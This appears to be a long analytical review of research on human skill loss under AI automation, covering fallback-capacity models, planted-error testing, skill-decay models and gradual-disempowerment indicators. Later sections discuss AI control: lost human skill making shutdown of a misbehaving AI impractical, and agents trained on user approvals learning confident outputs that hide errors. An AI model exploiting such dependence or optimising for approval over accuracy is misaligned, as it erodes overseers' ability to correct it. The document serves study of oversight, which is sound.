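The argument holds only if people contribute evidence while the checker is working and a better checker makes that contribution less valuable. In the fallback model by Singh and colleagues, by contrast, the worker is less productive than the AI while the AI is working, and skill becomes valuable later, when the AI fails or the firm competes for workers. Improving such an AI would not make human skill less useful during a failure, but the firm might give up more output each time a person did the work for practice.

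In their model, Gan and Gan prove that a better checker never leads the organisation to invest more in skill if the false-alarm rate is above 2.28 percent. Below that rate, the first bits of evidence may do little, because most faulty work still looks less suspicious than the strict threshold requires. More evidence from the checker can then make human skill more useful, but only when the staff and checker together find fewer than half of the errors. The result therefore still holds below 2.28 percent if the checker and untrained staff can together find at least half of the errors.

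Real people and tools may also complement each other in ways the model rules out. An expert might get more from the checker than a novice would by knowing which warnings to investigate. An organisation can test whether the checker adds more to the d' squared of skilled staff than to that of unskilled staff. However, one experiment, reported in *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage*, found that a diagnostic aid improved detection by novices but not by certified screeners, although the difference between the two groups' gains fell just short of statistical significance.

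The model also leaves out the out-of-the-loop problem and teams that fail to coordinate. It has no time limit for a decision, so a reviewer who needs a week counts the same as one who needs an hour. In the model, errors arrive at the same rate whether or not the checker is working. In practice, a major software update could both disable the checker and introduce new errors. An organisation that had planned for the usual error rate would then have too little skill.

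### Getting by with less skill

An organisation doesn't always need to train its staff up to the full requirement, because it can tell them to reject more work during an interruption. If they tolerate 20 percent false alarms instead of 5, the capability needed to find 90 percent of errors falls from 8.31 to 4.26. With no extra training, the organisation with the best checker would find 50.6 percent of errors instead of 21.5 percent when it first fails.

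This creates more work for whoever has to deal with the rejected changes. Suppose the staff review 1,000 changes, of which 10 are faulty. At the higher false-alarm rate, the organisation with the intermediate checker would catch about 8 of the 10 instead of 5, but would also hold back 198 sound changes instead of about 50. It may be able to cope with that for a few days, but a year of it could do serious damage.

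A second checker can also reduce the requirement. If a spare checker with a d' squared of 6 kept working, the staff would need a capability of only 2.31 to find 90 percent of errors at the usual false-alarm rate, slightly less than the 2.46 they have. But the two checkers must not fail together, and the spare must not share the staff's blind spots. Gan and Gan describe a reviewer and an AI model that both rely on the same faulty reference material.

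The simplest option is to delay decisions or suspend the service until the checker returns. If nothing goes ahead, no error gets through, so the staff need no checking ability in reserve. A company can postpone most software updates, but not an urgent security fix.

### Planting errors

To measure d', an organisation has to know which cases are faulty. Natural errors are often too rare, and nobody knows about the ones that everyone missed. Gan and Gan therefore suggest planting known errors in work that experts have already verified, and mixing it with verified work left unchanged.

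Airports already do something similar. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* explains that many countries require a system that projects a fictitious gun or bomb into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. Screeners who spot it learn immediately that it was a test, and those whose monthly results drop below a standard must take remedial training. The tests also give screeners practice, which helps maintain their skill but means that the scores describe people who regularly see threats. People tend to miss more when threats are very rare.

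The planted errors also have to resemble real ones. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger point out in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022) that some projected threats look unrealistic. A screener might learn to recognise the flaws in the images instead of the weapons.

Recent tests of AI reviewers show that scores depend heavily on which errors the tester plants. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. A test with only inserted mistakes would have made the systems look better. Litvak did not measure false alarms, so d' can't be calculated from the results. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) describes a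 more suitable design, in which AI systems review a clean copy of each paper as well as copies with subtle, clear and blatant errors. The same materials could be used to test human reviewers.

A test of fallback capacity should use cases that resemble the work people would face during an interruption. If the checker is likely to fail because the software has changed, testing the staff on familiar software will overstate what they can do. The staff should take the test with and without the checker, using new cases each time. Scoring the checker alone on current work can also reveal a silent failure, in which it continues to run but has become worse at finding errors.

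Gan and Gan suggest combining these tests with a minimum amount of unaided checking, and supervised practice for anyone who does less. US regulators have a similar rule for reactor operators, but it requires a fixed number of hours, whereas Gan and Gan would use the detection target to set the minimum.

### How many cases it takes

Repeated tests can in principle show how fast skill fades. An organisation can use regression to predict each person's next score from their previous score and records of their practice and training. The weight on the previous score is an estimate of *q*, the share of skill that survives each period. If the tests are four periods apart, the weight is an estimate of *q*⁴, so a value of 0.52 would imply that about 85 percent survives each period.

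Regression to the mean makes this estimate too low, because chance variation in the scores looks like lost skill. Gan and Gan's remedy is to split each test into two halves with different cases and use the score on one half to correct for chance in the other. This removes the bias, but the estimate may still be very imprecise.

With 100 faulty and 100 clean cases, the standard error of the example team's d' is about 0.25, and that of d' squared is about 0.8. This is precise enough to distinguish the team's d' squared of 2.71 from the 8.56 it needs. But in the model, one period without practice or training lowers d' squared by only 0.37, less than half the standard error of a single test. Comparing two tests is even less precise, because both contain random error. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a loss of 0.37, the organisation would need roughly 7,000 faulty and 7,000 clean cases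 in each test.

Waiting greatly reduces the number of cases needed. After five periods without practice or training, the loss would be about 1.4, and around 400 cases of each kind would be enough. The organisation could also pool results from many people, although differences in how fast they lose skill would add some uncertainty. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* also recommends pooling results to get a large enough sample, and using a large, representative set of threats.

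Adding clean cases is often the easiest way to estimate d' more precisely, because it does not require planting more errors. At a 5 percent false-alarm rate, 100 clean cases produce only about five false alarms, so one or two more or fewer noticeably change d'. With 400 clean cases and the same 100 faulty ones, the standard error of d' falls from 0.25 to 0.16.

Short tests of individuals are much less informative. *The conditional approach to evaluating detection performance* (Schwarz, 2021) gives an example of a test with 14 faulty and 14 clean cases. A measured d' of 1.13 has a standard error of 0.50, so the 95 percent interval runs from barely better than guessing to about twice the measured value. An organisation that used such a test to decide who was fit to take over would often misjudge people.

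### Introducing the checker in random order

A falling score would still not prove that the checker caused the decline. Gan and Gan propose a stepped-wedge trial, in which every team eventually gets the checker, in random order. All the teams take an unaided test before anyone has the checker, and again each time more teams get it. The teams still waiting show how much scores are changing for other reasons, such as a new type of work. The Polish colonoscopy study had no such comparison.

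Because more teams have the tool later in the trial, *Introducing the new CONSORT extension for stepped-wedge cluster randomised trials*, a guide to reporting these trials, recommends that researchers explain how they adjusted for calendar time. That adjustment is not enough if the tool's effect grows the longer people use it, as one would expect of skill atrophy. Kenny, Voldal and colleagues (2021) show in *Analysis of stepped wedge cluster randomized trials* that the usual analysis, which assumes an immediate and constant effect, can then be badly wrong.

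Suppose four groups of teams adopt the tool one after another, with five rounds of tests. If teams keep 85 percent of their capability each period and nothing replaces the rest, they have lost 15, 28, 39 and 48 percent after one, two, three and four periods, an average of about 32 percent. Under plausible assumptions about how much teams differ, Kenny and colleagues' formula implies that the usual analysis would estimate a loss of only about 13 percent. If teams had instead lost nothing after the first period and 1, 3 and 6 points after the second, third and fourth, the same analysis would estimate a gain of 0.75 points even though they had lost capability.

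Researchers can avoid this error by estimating a separate effect for each length of time since adoption, but they need far more data. *Factors affecting power in stepped wedge trials when the treatment effect varies* (Kenny, Voldal and colleagues, 2025) reports that estimating the average effect this way takes roughly 2.5 to 3 times as many people. In a trial with six steps, measuring a very small effect one step after adoption requires about 100 people per team in each round, while measuring it six steps after requires nearly 800. This is because every group contributes to the early estimate, but only the group that adopted the tool first has used it for all six steps.

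Those figures apply when each round tests different people. Testing the same staff repeatedly should require fewer, because their earlier scores account for much of the difference between them. Kenny and colleagues also find that adding rounds of testing before anyone has the tool helps considerably, while adding them at the end helps surprisingly little, because by then every team has the tool and there are none without it to compare against.

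Gan and Gan would also assign extra training at random to some of the teams. If those teams' unaided scores held up while the other teams' fell, lost practice would be a likely cause, and the organisation would know it could keep the checker and prevent the loss with extra training. Waiting for real breakdowns would be cheaper, but breakdowns may happen when the work is unusually difficult, so poor results during them would not show that staff had lost skill.

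## Models of how skill is lost and whether it returns

Gan and Gan assume that training works as well after years of automation as it did before. If people who have lost most of a skill also become slow to relearn it, an organisation that lets its reserve run down may never get it back. Park, Kim and Han model this possibility in *The enrichment paradox* (2026) and conclude that dependence on AI can become practically irreversible.

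### The two equations

The model tracks H, people's capability without AI, and D, the share of tasks they delegate to it. Both run from 0 to 1. The AI's capability, K, is on the same scale as H and stays fixed.

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

dD/dt = γ(K − H)D(1 − D) + δD(1 − D)D̄

In the first equation, the part before the minus sign is learning, and α sets its speed. The factor (1 − D) means people learn only from tasks they do themselves, and (1 − H) slows learning as they approach full skill. The factor (H + ε) makes learning depend on what people already know, with a small constant ε (0.01) that lets them start again from nothing. The part after the minus sign is forgetting, which happens at rate β and increases with delegation.

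In the second equation, people delegate more when the AI is better than they are and less when it is worse, and γ sets how strongly they respond. They also copy one another. D̄ is the average delegation in the population, and δ is the strength of the social pressure. The factor D(1 − D) makes delegation change slowly when almost nobody or almost everybody delegates.

When K is below 1, the equations have two stable outcomes. If K is 0.9, for example, highly skilled people who delegate little are better than the AI, so they delegate even less, keep practising and end up with full capability and no delegation. People with a capability of 0.6 who already delegate a lot are worse than the AI, so they delegate more, practise less and fall further behind, until they delegate everything and have no capability left. Once K reaches 1, only this dependent outcome is stable, because even full skill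 no longer beats the AI.

### The threshold at 0.85

Park and colleagues put the critical level of AI capability (K) at about 0.85, defining it as the point where human capability falls most steeply, although the behavior of their equations changes qualitatively at K = 1. The 0.85 figure comes from a simulation of 100 people over 200 steps, with some random variation. The people's average capability ended above 0.80 when K was below 0.80, but was 0.594 at K = 0.85, 0.162 at 0.90 and 0.045 at 0.95.

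The simulated people started with a capability of about 0.8 and delegated 10 percent of their tasks, so an AI at 0.85 was better than most of them from the start. When Park and colleagues started the equations at a capability of 0.95, with 2 percent delegated, capability stayed near 1 for every K below 1. The threshold therefore depends heavily on how skilled people are when the AI is introduced. Changing the rates of learning, forgetting and adoption shifted the threshold only within a range of about 0.82 to 0.92, but those checks did not vary starting skill.

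To place real systems on this scale, the researchers divided AI scores on four tests of general knowledge, programming, medicine and law by the scores of human experts. The ratio was 0.57 for GPT-3.5, 0.86 for GPT-4 and 0.96 for GPT-4.1, from April 2025. With a less favourable estimate of its bar exam result, GPT-4's ratio falls to 0.83, just under the threshold. The ratio is also a doubtful proxy for K, since a system can match experts on an exam and still leave them much of the job.

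In Park and colleagues' simulation, making people do 20 percent of tasks without AI, or about one day a week, slowed the loss of capability but did not prevent most of it, contrary to the paper's claim that this would preserve most of their capability. With K at 0.9, people started at 0.8 and ended at 0.305 with the policy, compared with 0.159 without it. Final capability was 92 percent higher with the policy, but still less than a third of full capability. Doing 40 percent of tasks without AI left people at 0.528.

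### Four rates from four numbers

The researchers estimated the forgetting rate β in four fields. With full delegation, D is 1 and the learning part of the first equation disappears. What remains is exponential decay, in which people lose the same fraction of their remaining skill in every period, and

β = −ln(1 − decline) / time

A decline of 17 percent over four sessions gives a rate of −ln(0.83)/4 = 0.186/4, or 0.047 per session. The other three rates are calculated the same way.

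| Field | Decline and period | Rate | Time to lose half | What the decline comes from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths | 17% in 4 sessions | 0.047 per session | 15 sessions | A gap between two groups of students |
| Colonoscopy | 21% in 12 weeks | 0.020 per week | 35 weeks | A lower detection rate after AI arrived |
| Navigation | 30% in 36 months | 0.010 per month | 6 years | A correlation among 13 drivers |
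| Flying | 38% in 240 months | 0.002 per month | 29 years | The share of 16 pilots who made an error |

The arithmetic is correct, but it cannot test the model. The formula turns any decline into a rate, so it would have fitted a loss of 5 percent or 90 percent equally well. Park and colleagues acknowledge that a single measurement leaves no data for testing the model, but argue that the model is valuable because the same equations work in four fields. However, any formula with one adjustable number would also fit the data in all four.

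They also say the rates differ by a factor of up to about 25, which they attribute to real differences between skills. But that factor compares a rate per session with a rate per month. In the same units, the colonoscopy rate is about 43 times the flying rate.

Three of the four declines do not measure lost skill. The Turkish students who used the chatbot learned less than their classmates, but nobody showed that they had forgotten anything. Their 17 percent deficit is an average gap across separate exams, not a loss that built up over four sessions. The drivers' 30 percent decline is inferred from the correlation of −0.68, which does not give an average loss.

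The 38 percent for pilots comes from Casner's navigation test, in which six of 16 flew the wrong heading. Park and colleagues assume that nearly all of them could once have done this correctly, and that a 38 percent failure rate means a 38 percent loss of capability. The confidence interval for that failure rate gives forgetting rates from 0.0007 to 0.0044 per month. The estimate depends even more on which error is counted. Nobody missed a speed assignment, which would imply no forgetting, while 15 of the 16 made at least one error, which would imply a rate of 0.012 per month.

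Only the colonoscopy figure compares the same people before and after, and the formula's prediction for them looks wrong. At 0.02 per week, the Polish doctors' unaided detection rate would fall from 28.4 percent to about 10 percent in a year. But Okumura and colleagues followed Japanese doctors who also worked both with and without AI, and found no decline over three years.

The full model can avoid this prediction because the Polish doctors still did nearly half of their diagnostic colonoscopies without AI, which brings the learning term back. But the outcome depends on the learning rate α, which none of the four studies measured. Park and colleagues set α to 1 when estimating the forgetting rates and to 0.05 in their simulations. If the doctors keep doing 47 percent of examinations unaided and the loss from the rest stays at 0.02 per week, an α of 1 leaves them with about 96 percent of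 full skill in the long run, which is too small a loss to explain the Polish result. An α of 0.05 leaves them with about 20 percent, which would be disastrous.

### The fit to school test scores

Park and colleagues tested the model more seriously with PISA, the OECD's international assessment of 15-year-olds. They fitted the first equation to 102 average maths scores from 15 countries between 2003 and 2022, using each country's internet adoption as its level of delegation. The model explained 94.6 percent of the variation with three adjustable numbers: α (0.013), β (0.004) and a factor that converts capability into PISA points.

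That is less impressive than it sounds, because much of the variation between the 102 scores comes from lasting differences between countries. A model that repeated each country's first score would probably explain a good deal of it. The equation also needs a starting capability for each country. If the researchers took these from the first scores, as the count of three implies, the model uses 15 more numbers than they counted.

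This matters for their comparison with simpler models. They used the BIC, which rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters, so lower is better. Their model scored 521, against 547 for exponential decay and 541 for a straight line, both fitted separately to each country. The two simpler models fitted the scores more closely, but the BIC penalised them for having separate parameters for each country. Counting 15 starting values as parameters would add about 69 to their model's score, making it the worst of the three.

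The timing of the decline is another problem. The OECD average fell from 500 to 489 between 2003 and 2018, then to 472 in 2022, so 17 of the 28 points were lost in the four years that included the pandemic. If β is a yearly rate, as the size of the decline implies, even complete delegation could lower a score by only 0.4 percent a year, or about 8 points in four years. Something else must have caused at least half of the 17-point drop. Park and colleagues point out that scores were already falling before the pandemic and fell faster in countries with more internet use, but accept that this does not establish the cause.

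PISA also tests a new group of 15-year-olds each time. If internet use does lower the scores, it is most likely because students learn less, whereas β describes people forgetting what they knew.

The next round of results offers a fairer test, because the researchers did not have it when they fitted the model. Education International's *New PISA report reveals decline in student performance amid chronic teacher shortage* (2026) states that results have largely stagnated or kept falling in many countries since 2022. The teachers' union federation blames shorter attention spans, excessive use of AI and a lack of teachers, so a further fall would not by itself favour the model. But with its fitted numbers, the model predicts that delegation should lower no country's score by more than about 6 points in three years. Anyone could keep the three fitted numbers unchanged, calculate a 2025 score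 for each country and compare it with the OECD's *Student performance in PISA 2025*.

### How long recovery takes in the model

Park and colleagues write that a society that delegated for a decade would need centuries of practice without AI to recover. In their supplement, going from no capability to half takes about 2,000 time units, but their main text gives a recovery time of 77.8 units for the same ε. Solving the first equation with D set to 0 and the simulation's rates gives about 92 units.

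Losing the skill takes about as long as regaining it. With everything delegated, capability falls from 0.8 to 0.05 in about 92 time units, and with the AI removed it returns to 0.8 in about 82. At the much slower PISA rates, recovery takes about 320 years, but the loss would have taken nearly 700. Recovery from almost nothing starts slowly in this model, but a loss that took a decade would not take centuries to reverse.

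The second equation makes the dependent outcome stable, because people with little skill keep delegating to an AI that is better than they are and so never begin to relearn. Park and colleagues cite the Turkish students with the guided tutor as early support for their account of recovery, but those students had not lost a skill and regained it. They acknowledge that current evidence does not support the threshold or the two stable outcomes, and that the threshold is a hypothesis. Testing the claim about recovery requires taking the tool away and observing whether skill returns.

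### An accounting firm without its software

One Finnish accounting firm did this unintentionally. Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues describe what happened at the firm, which they call AccComp, in *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (2018) and more fully in *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (2023). AccComp had nearly 1,000 employees and kept the books of other businesses.

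Part of the accountants' work at AccComp was managing fixed assets such as buildings and machinery. A company spreads the cost of an asset over several years as depreciation, but in Finland the amount in its accounts can differ from the amount it reports for tax. Accountants have to record the difference every year, or it grows and becomes hard to trace. AccComp used specialised software that calculated both amounts, recorded the difference, filled in a report that looked like the tax form and suggested answers to questions the tax office might ask. One accountant pasted those answers straight into replies.

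In 2015 AccComp replaced this software with a general accounting system that had no such functions, and the accountants had to do the work in spreadsheets. They asked for similar automation in the new system but could not list everything they needed because they did not know everything the old software had done. Nobody recorded the depreciation differences. Managers had not tested the accountants' unaided skill, and the firm discovered the problem when the tax agency and clients began asking why balance sheets did not match. By then, according to the 2018 account, two years of entries were missing.

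The firm had tried to keep some expertise by appointing one accountant to attend outside training and teach the others, but that person left soon after the change. The software could also display explanations of its calculations, but the accountants rarely looked at them. When the head of the unit asked where some figures in a tax report came from, an accountant said they came from the software's report.

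To recover, AccComp first hired consultants from the software's vendor, who traced the missing amounts and corrected the reports. The accountants worked out the old software's logic from its stored records, studied the tax rules and consulted colleagues in other departments. The firm ran workshops on example cases, made outside training compulsory and had staff write manuals. By mid-2017, about two years after the withdrawal, skills were clearly improving. The firm then began automating some repetitive steps again.

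This is the best-documented withdrawal in office work, but it is small. Only three people at the firm had used both the old software and the new system. One had lost skills through disuse, while another had never done the work by hand and so had never acquired them. The case therefore involves never-skilling as well as atrophy. The researchers relied on interviews, and the length of exposure is uncertain. The firm had used the software for over a decade according to the first account, but for seven years according to the second.

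AccComp's recovery counts against the idea that such losses are nearly permanent, but the company could draw on knowledge that had survived elsewhere, including the vendor's consultants, the head of the unit and the written tax rules. A profession in which everyone had relied on the same software for a generation would have fewer people to ask. In Park's model, this help is part of ε, and raising ε from 0.01 to 0.25 cuts the estimated recovery time from 77.8 units to 28.

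### Which workers a firm keeps in practice

AccComp's managers said they had not recognised the risk. A firm that does recognise it may still let skill decline, because practice reduces current output. Singh and colleagues ask which workers' skills a profit-seeking firm would maintain through practice. They distinguish an AI's capability (how good its work is when it functions) from its reliability (how often it functions). A coding assistant can become much better at writing code without having fewer outages.

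If workers cannot change employers, the firm provides practice only as insurance against failures. It gives the most practice to its least skilled workers because they have the most room to improve. If workers can move and firms all pay similar wages, a firm can also attract people by offering work that builds skill. It may then give the most practice to its best workers instead, because workers who are already nearly as good as the AI gain the most in the labour market from extra skill, and the firm loses little output by letting them do the work.

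Greater reliability makes a fallback less necessary, but it does not always reduce practice. Singh and colleagues assume that people learn best alongside a system that mostly works and occasionally fails, so practice can peak at an intermediate level of reliability. Greater capability does not change how often the AI fails, but it can increase practice when workers can change jobs, because in the model a better AI gives them more to learn from.

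That last assumption is doubtful for tools that give finished answers, as the Turkish experiment showed. Competition for workers also protects skill only if people can tell which jobs build it, and the students who learned less with the chatbot did not notice that they had. The model also represents each worker separately. A hospital or software team may need one person who can handle the hardest failure, and spreading practice among the least skilled would not necessarily produce that person.

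### Losing skill with full foresight

Caosun and Aral (2026), in *The Augmentation Trap*, show that even someone who foresees the whole decline may choose it. In the simplest version of their model, the AI helps skilled and unskilled workers equally. If S is the worker's skill and u is the share of work done with AI, output is

S + au − u²

where *a* is the AI's own contribution and the last term reflects that people hand over the easiest tasks first. A worker who never uses AI keeps a skill of 1 and produces 1 per period. For a worker who does, skill drifts towards 1 − u.

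With *a* set to 1 and the rates that Caosun and Aral use in one of their illustrations, a decision-maker who discounts the future at 10 percent per period would choose to do 12.5 percent of the work with AI. Output jumps to 1.11, then declines with the worker's skill. It drops below its original level of 1 after about seven periods and settles permanently at 0.98. The choice is still rational because the early gains outweigh the later losses, giving a discounted total of 10.16, compared with 10 without AI.

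If a manager who discounts the future at 50 percent decides for the same worker, the manager chooses 31 percent, the worker's skill falls to 0.69, and output settles at 0.90. At the worker's own 10 percent discount rate, the total is worth 9.8, so the worker would have been better off if the AI had never been introduced. Caosun and Aral call this the augmentation trap. It can also arise when a firm ignores what the skill is worth to the worker elsewhere.

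When the AI's usefulness depends less on expertise, a workforce in their model can split, with experienced workers reaching their full potential while beginners lose all their skill. Cai (2026), in *The AI Skill Trap*, finds a similar split in a model of the whole economy, where one group is highly skilled and another depends entirely on AI. Both results are calculated from chosen numbers, and neither model shows how common such a split is.

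*The Capability Transfer* (2026) applies the trap to whole firms and argues that managers fall into it because their accounts record this quarter's output but not unaided skill or the time needed to rebuild it. AccComp fits this description, since its accounts would have shown the time the software saved but not the resulting loss of expertise.

### Skill that could return but does not

Caosun and Aral's model differs from Park's in how people relearn. In theirs, anyone who stops using AI closes a fixed fraction of the gap to full skill in each period, however little skill remains. Skill therefore stays low only while people keep using AI. Low skill can still last indefinitely, as Lambiotte (2026) shows in *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption*, using a model in which people imitate whoever is currently doing better.

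In Lambiotte's model, where a fully skilled person's unaided work is worth 1, a population of experts takes up AI only if AI-assisted work is worth more than 1. Once everyone depends on AI, people return to unaided work only if the value of AI-assisted work falls below about 0.32, at the model's default learning speed. Between those values, a population that has switched to AI keeps using it, although it would do better with its old skills. A temporary period of cheap AI can therefore cause lasting dependence on it.

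Giving up AI is hard because people who do so start with almost no skill and do worse than everyone else, so few people copy them and they may soon switch back. Doubling the speed of relearning raises the point of return from 0.32 to 0.49. The speed of forgetting has no effect on it, because someone who has relied on AI for long enough starts again from nothing, however fast they forgot. If this is right, research on automation has concentrated too much on how fast skill fades and too little on how fast it comes back.

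People in Lambiotte's model look only at current results, whereas a real firm can plan for a bad year. AccComp's accountants wanted the automation back, and they relearned the work because managers refused to restore it. If the choice had been theirs, they might never have relearned the work.

### Retests after the tool is gone

Organisations rarely record what happens to people's skills after they withdraw a system. *AI Debris* (Frimpong, 2026) gives the example of Amazon's abandoned hiring tool. Reports explain why the company dropped it, but no independent account shows how years of seeing its scores affected recruiters' own judgement.

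Repeated unaided tests after a withdrawal could distinguish between the models if some people had lost much more skill than others. With Park's simulation rates, someone left with half of full skill initially relearns about four and a half times as fast as someone left with 5 percent. In Caosun and Aral's model, the person with 5 percent initially improves almost twice as fast as the person with half, because they have further to go. A single retest would not reveal this difference, because both models can predict the same score after, say, six months. The tests therefore have to begin soon after the withdrawal and continue until scores level off.

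AccComp could have tested its accountants on comparable sets of depreciation cases before it introduced the software, on the day it withdrew the software, and every three months afterwards. The early scores would have shown whether accountants had lost the skill or never learned it, which matters because a beginner's progress is weak evidence of whether lost skill returns. The later scores would have measured the training lag in Gan and Gan's reserve formula. Some accountants would have had to keep the software and take the same tests, because the practice gained from repeated testing could itself raise scores.

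Skill may also stay low because people cannot relearn it or because they choose not to. A firm could test which by offering two randomly assigned groups the same training, then taking the tool away from one and letting the other decide whether to use it. If neither group's unaided scores recovered, the loss would look close to permanent. If scores recovered only in the group without the tool, the skill would be recoverable, but the firm could not rely on people to recover it while the tool remained available.

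## Retained human ability as a measure of gradual loss of control

A whole society, like AccComp, could become unable to manage without a tool it is free to give up. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state even if no AI tried to seize power.

They argue that these systems serve people fairly well today because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and because the systems need people. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, who can refuse orders. If AI does this work better and more cheaply, firms and states that keep relying on people will fall behind those that do not. A government that lives on taxes from AI companies then has less reason to listen to its citizens, as in some states that live on oil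 revenue. Losses of human influence in one area also spread to others, because companies that no longer need workers can still spend money on lobbying.

This reasoning rests on incentives and historical parallels, and it requires AI that can compete with people at almost everything. To measure the process, Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of the economy, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, the share of popular culture that people create, and the complexity of legislation. None of these would show what people could do if they took the work back. AI might make half of the major corporate decisions in each of two countries, but one could return to human managers within a week while the other had hardly any managers left who could make those decisions.

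Measuring retained ability would fill that gap, but it would be a poor measure of influence. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people have influence largely because others need them. A country could keep thousands of capable officials in reserve and still ignore them. Their ability bears on the narrower question of whether the country could reverse its decision to rely on AI.

### A switch nobody can afford to use

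*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes how an organisation can keep the legal authority and physical access to shut down an AI system, yet find it very hard to do so because it has no workable alternative. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that what matters is whether delegation remains reversible in practice.

Suppose a port relies on AI to plan the loading of ships, and discovers that the AI gives one shipping company's vessels priority. The port can turn the AI off in a minute. But if its planners can handle only 30 ships a day by hand and 100 arrive, it will probably leave the AI running while it looks for another solution. The supplier knows this, so the port has little leverage when it demands a fix. Lost ability can therefore weaken control even if nobody ever tries to turn the AI off.

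The port needs more than retained skill. Sienicki and Sienicki list six factors that affect whether people can intervene: their ability to locate, observe and isolate the harmful process, their authority to act, their dependence on the system, and whether they have an independent fallback. They do not say how to measure or combine these factors. Skill contributes most directly to the fallback, but it also helps people observe the problem, since a planner who has never loaded a ship may not notice a bad plan.

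They also distinguish dependence from permanent disempowerment, which would require that recovery was no longer realistic. A low score on an unaided test cannot show that recovery is unrealistic. The port could perhaps train new planners in two years, and the models of skill loss give different predictions about how easily such ability returns.

Mitchell and colleagues, who argue that supervising AI agents erodes the supervisors' skills, also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers train agents on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, the training rewards confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. Errors would then become harder to find as the supervisors' skills declined. The loop is plausible, but they present it as a risk and do not measure it.

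They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, and reply that a search engine returns documents for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise as they happen. This difference is a good reason to expect adaptation to be harder, but not to rule it out. Repeatedly testing people without agents would show whether they were adapting.

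### An illustrative indicator

A government could list its critical functions and, for each one, divide the capacity people hold by the capacity they would need during an interruption. A ratio below 1 means people could not keep the function going to the required standard. The figures below are invented to show the calculation.

| Function | Needed during an interruption | Achieved in unaided tests | Ratio |
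|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency scans read correctly | 500 a day | 600 a day | 1.2 |
| Ambulance calls dispatched | 100 an hour | 120 an hour | 1.2 |
| Benefit claims decided correctly | 10,000 a week | 12,000 a week | 1.2 |
| Electricity substations restarted by hand | 20 a day | 6 a day | 0.3 |
| Six other functions | Varies | Varies | 1.2 each |

The number of functions with a ratio below 1, listed by name, is a better headline figure than the average ratio. Here that is one function out of ten, restarting the electricity grid, which the country cannot do in time. The average is 1.11, which looks comfortable, but it includes surpluses elsewhere, such as spare ambulance dispatchers, who cannot help restart the grid. Hospitals and benefit offices also need electricity, so a grid failure could disable functions that look safe in the table.

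Another problem with averages is that the size of a ratio depends on the scale. The reviewers in Gan and Gan's main example have 0.30 of the capability they need. Measured by the share of errors they can find, they reach 50 percent against a target of 90 percent, a ratio of 0.56. Both ratios correctly put the team below 1, but they would affect an average very differently.

The government also has to avoid counting the same people twice. Suppose 60 engineers are the reserve for both the electricity grid and the water supply, and each service would need 50 of them if its AI failed. Taken separately, each service has a ratio of 1.2. If both use the same AI supplier and it fails, 60 engineers face the work of 100, and the ratio is 0.6. The indicator should therefore include a scenario in which everything that depends on one supplier fails at once.

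Random error can also push a measured ratio below 1. If all ten functions had a true ratio of 1.1, and each measurement had a standard error of 0.1, there would be about an 82 percent chance that at least one measured ratio fell below 1. Evaluators should therefore retest after a single low result before declaring a crisis, and should publish ratios with their margins of error.

### Choosing the functions and the testers

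The obvious functions to test are those that AI mostly performs and whose interruption would hurt people within days. An outside body should choose them, because a ministry choosing its own might leave out the ones it expected to fail. That body could also test a random sample of less prominent functions, since nobody can be sure in advance which ones matter.

Some of the tests should cover the work of governing. Kulveit and colleagues worry that AI could help write laws that people can no longer understand. Testers could give legislative staff a new bill and ask them to explain, without AI, what it would change. This would measure understanding more directly than measuring the complexity of the text.

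The organisation that performs a function usually knows best how to test it, but it has the most to gain from an easy test. Leaving records entirely to the operators is also risky, as the FAA found when it could not say how often airline pilots flew by hand. It would be reasonable for the organisation to provide the facilities and realistic cases, while outside examiners choose whom to test, decide which cases to use and set the standard.

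How often to test depends on how fast the skill fades and how long training takes. A team with a ratio of 1.2 that loses 10 percent of its capacity a year falls below 1 after about 21 months. If new training takes a year to take effect, the team has to start it within about nine months, when the ratio is 1.11. An annual test could miss that date. Testing every six months would be safer, though the change between two tests would often be too small to distinguish from chance. The organisation should therefore start training when the ratio gets close to 1.11 rather than wait for proof of a decline.

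Staff turnover also affects the ratio. A team that needs 50 qualified people and has 60 will have 48 after four years if six leave and three newcomers qualify each year. Testers should therefore publish the current ratio with a forecast based on expected retirements and recruitment.

Junior recruitment may soon fall. VCPost's *More Companies Looking To Slash Junior Roles* (2026) describes a survey of 415 chief executives by the Oliver Wyman Forum and the New York Stock Exchange. Nearly 43 percent expected to reduce their focus on entry-level hiring, compared with 17 percent a year earlier, and about a third planned to prioritise mid-level workers. This can work for a single firm, but mid-level workers have to start as juniors somewhere. These are plans, so the actual change in hiring may be smaller.

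Kulveit and colleagues describe a related process they call anticipatory disinvestment. If people expect AI to take over a task, they have less reason to learn it and firms have less reason to teach it, even while AI still cannot do it. The supply of skilled people can therefore shrink before automation arrives. A government that first measured skills only after automation arrived would have a baseline that had already dropped.

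### How organisations could game it

Once a government publishes a target, organisations can meet it without becoming more capable. The easiest way is to lower the required capacity, for instance by letting benefit claimants wait eight weeks instead of two. An organisation could also rehearse the expected test, or keep a small expert team that takes every test while everyone else loses practice. Publishing both halves of the ratio, picking participants at random and giving no notice of tests would make these tactics harder.

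Mitchell and colleagues warn of the same problem with measures of how well people supervise AI. They suggest planting known errors in an agent's output and responding to missed ones with a break, a change of task or retraining. They also point out that this is workplace surveillance, and that managers could use the data to judge employees' performance. Employees who feared that would have a strong reason to get secret help from AI or to tell each other about the planted errors. If the aim is to measure the capacity of a whole function, examiners can report group results and keep individual scores from managers.

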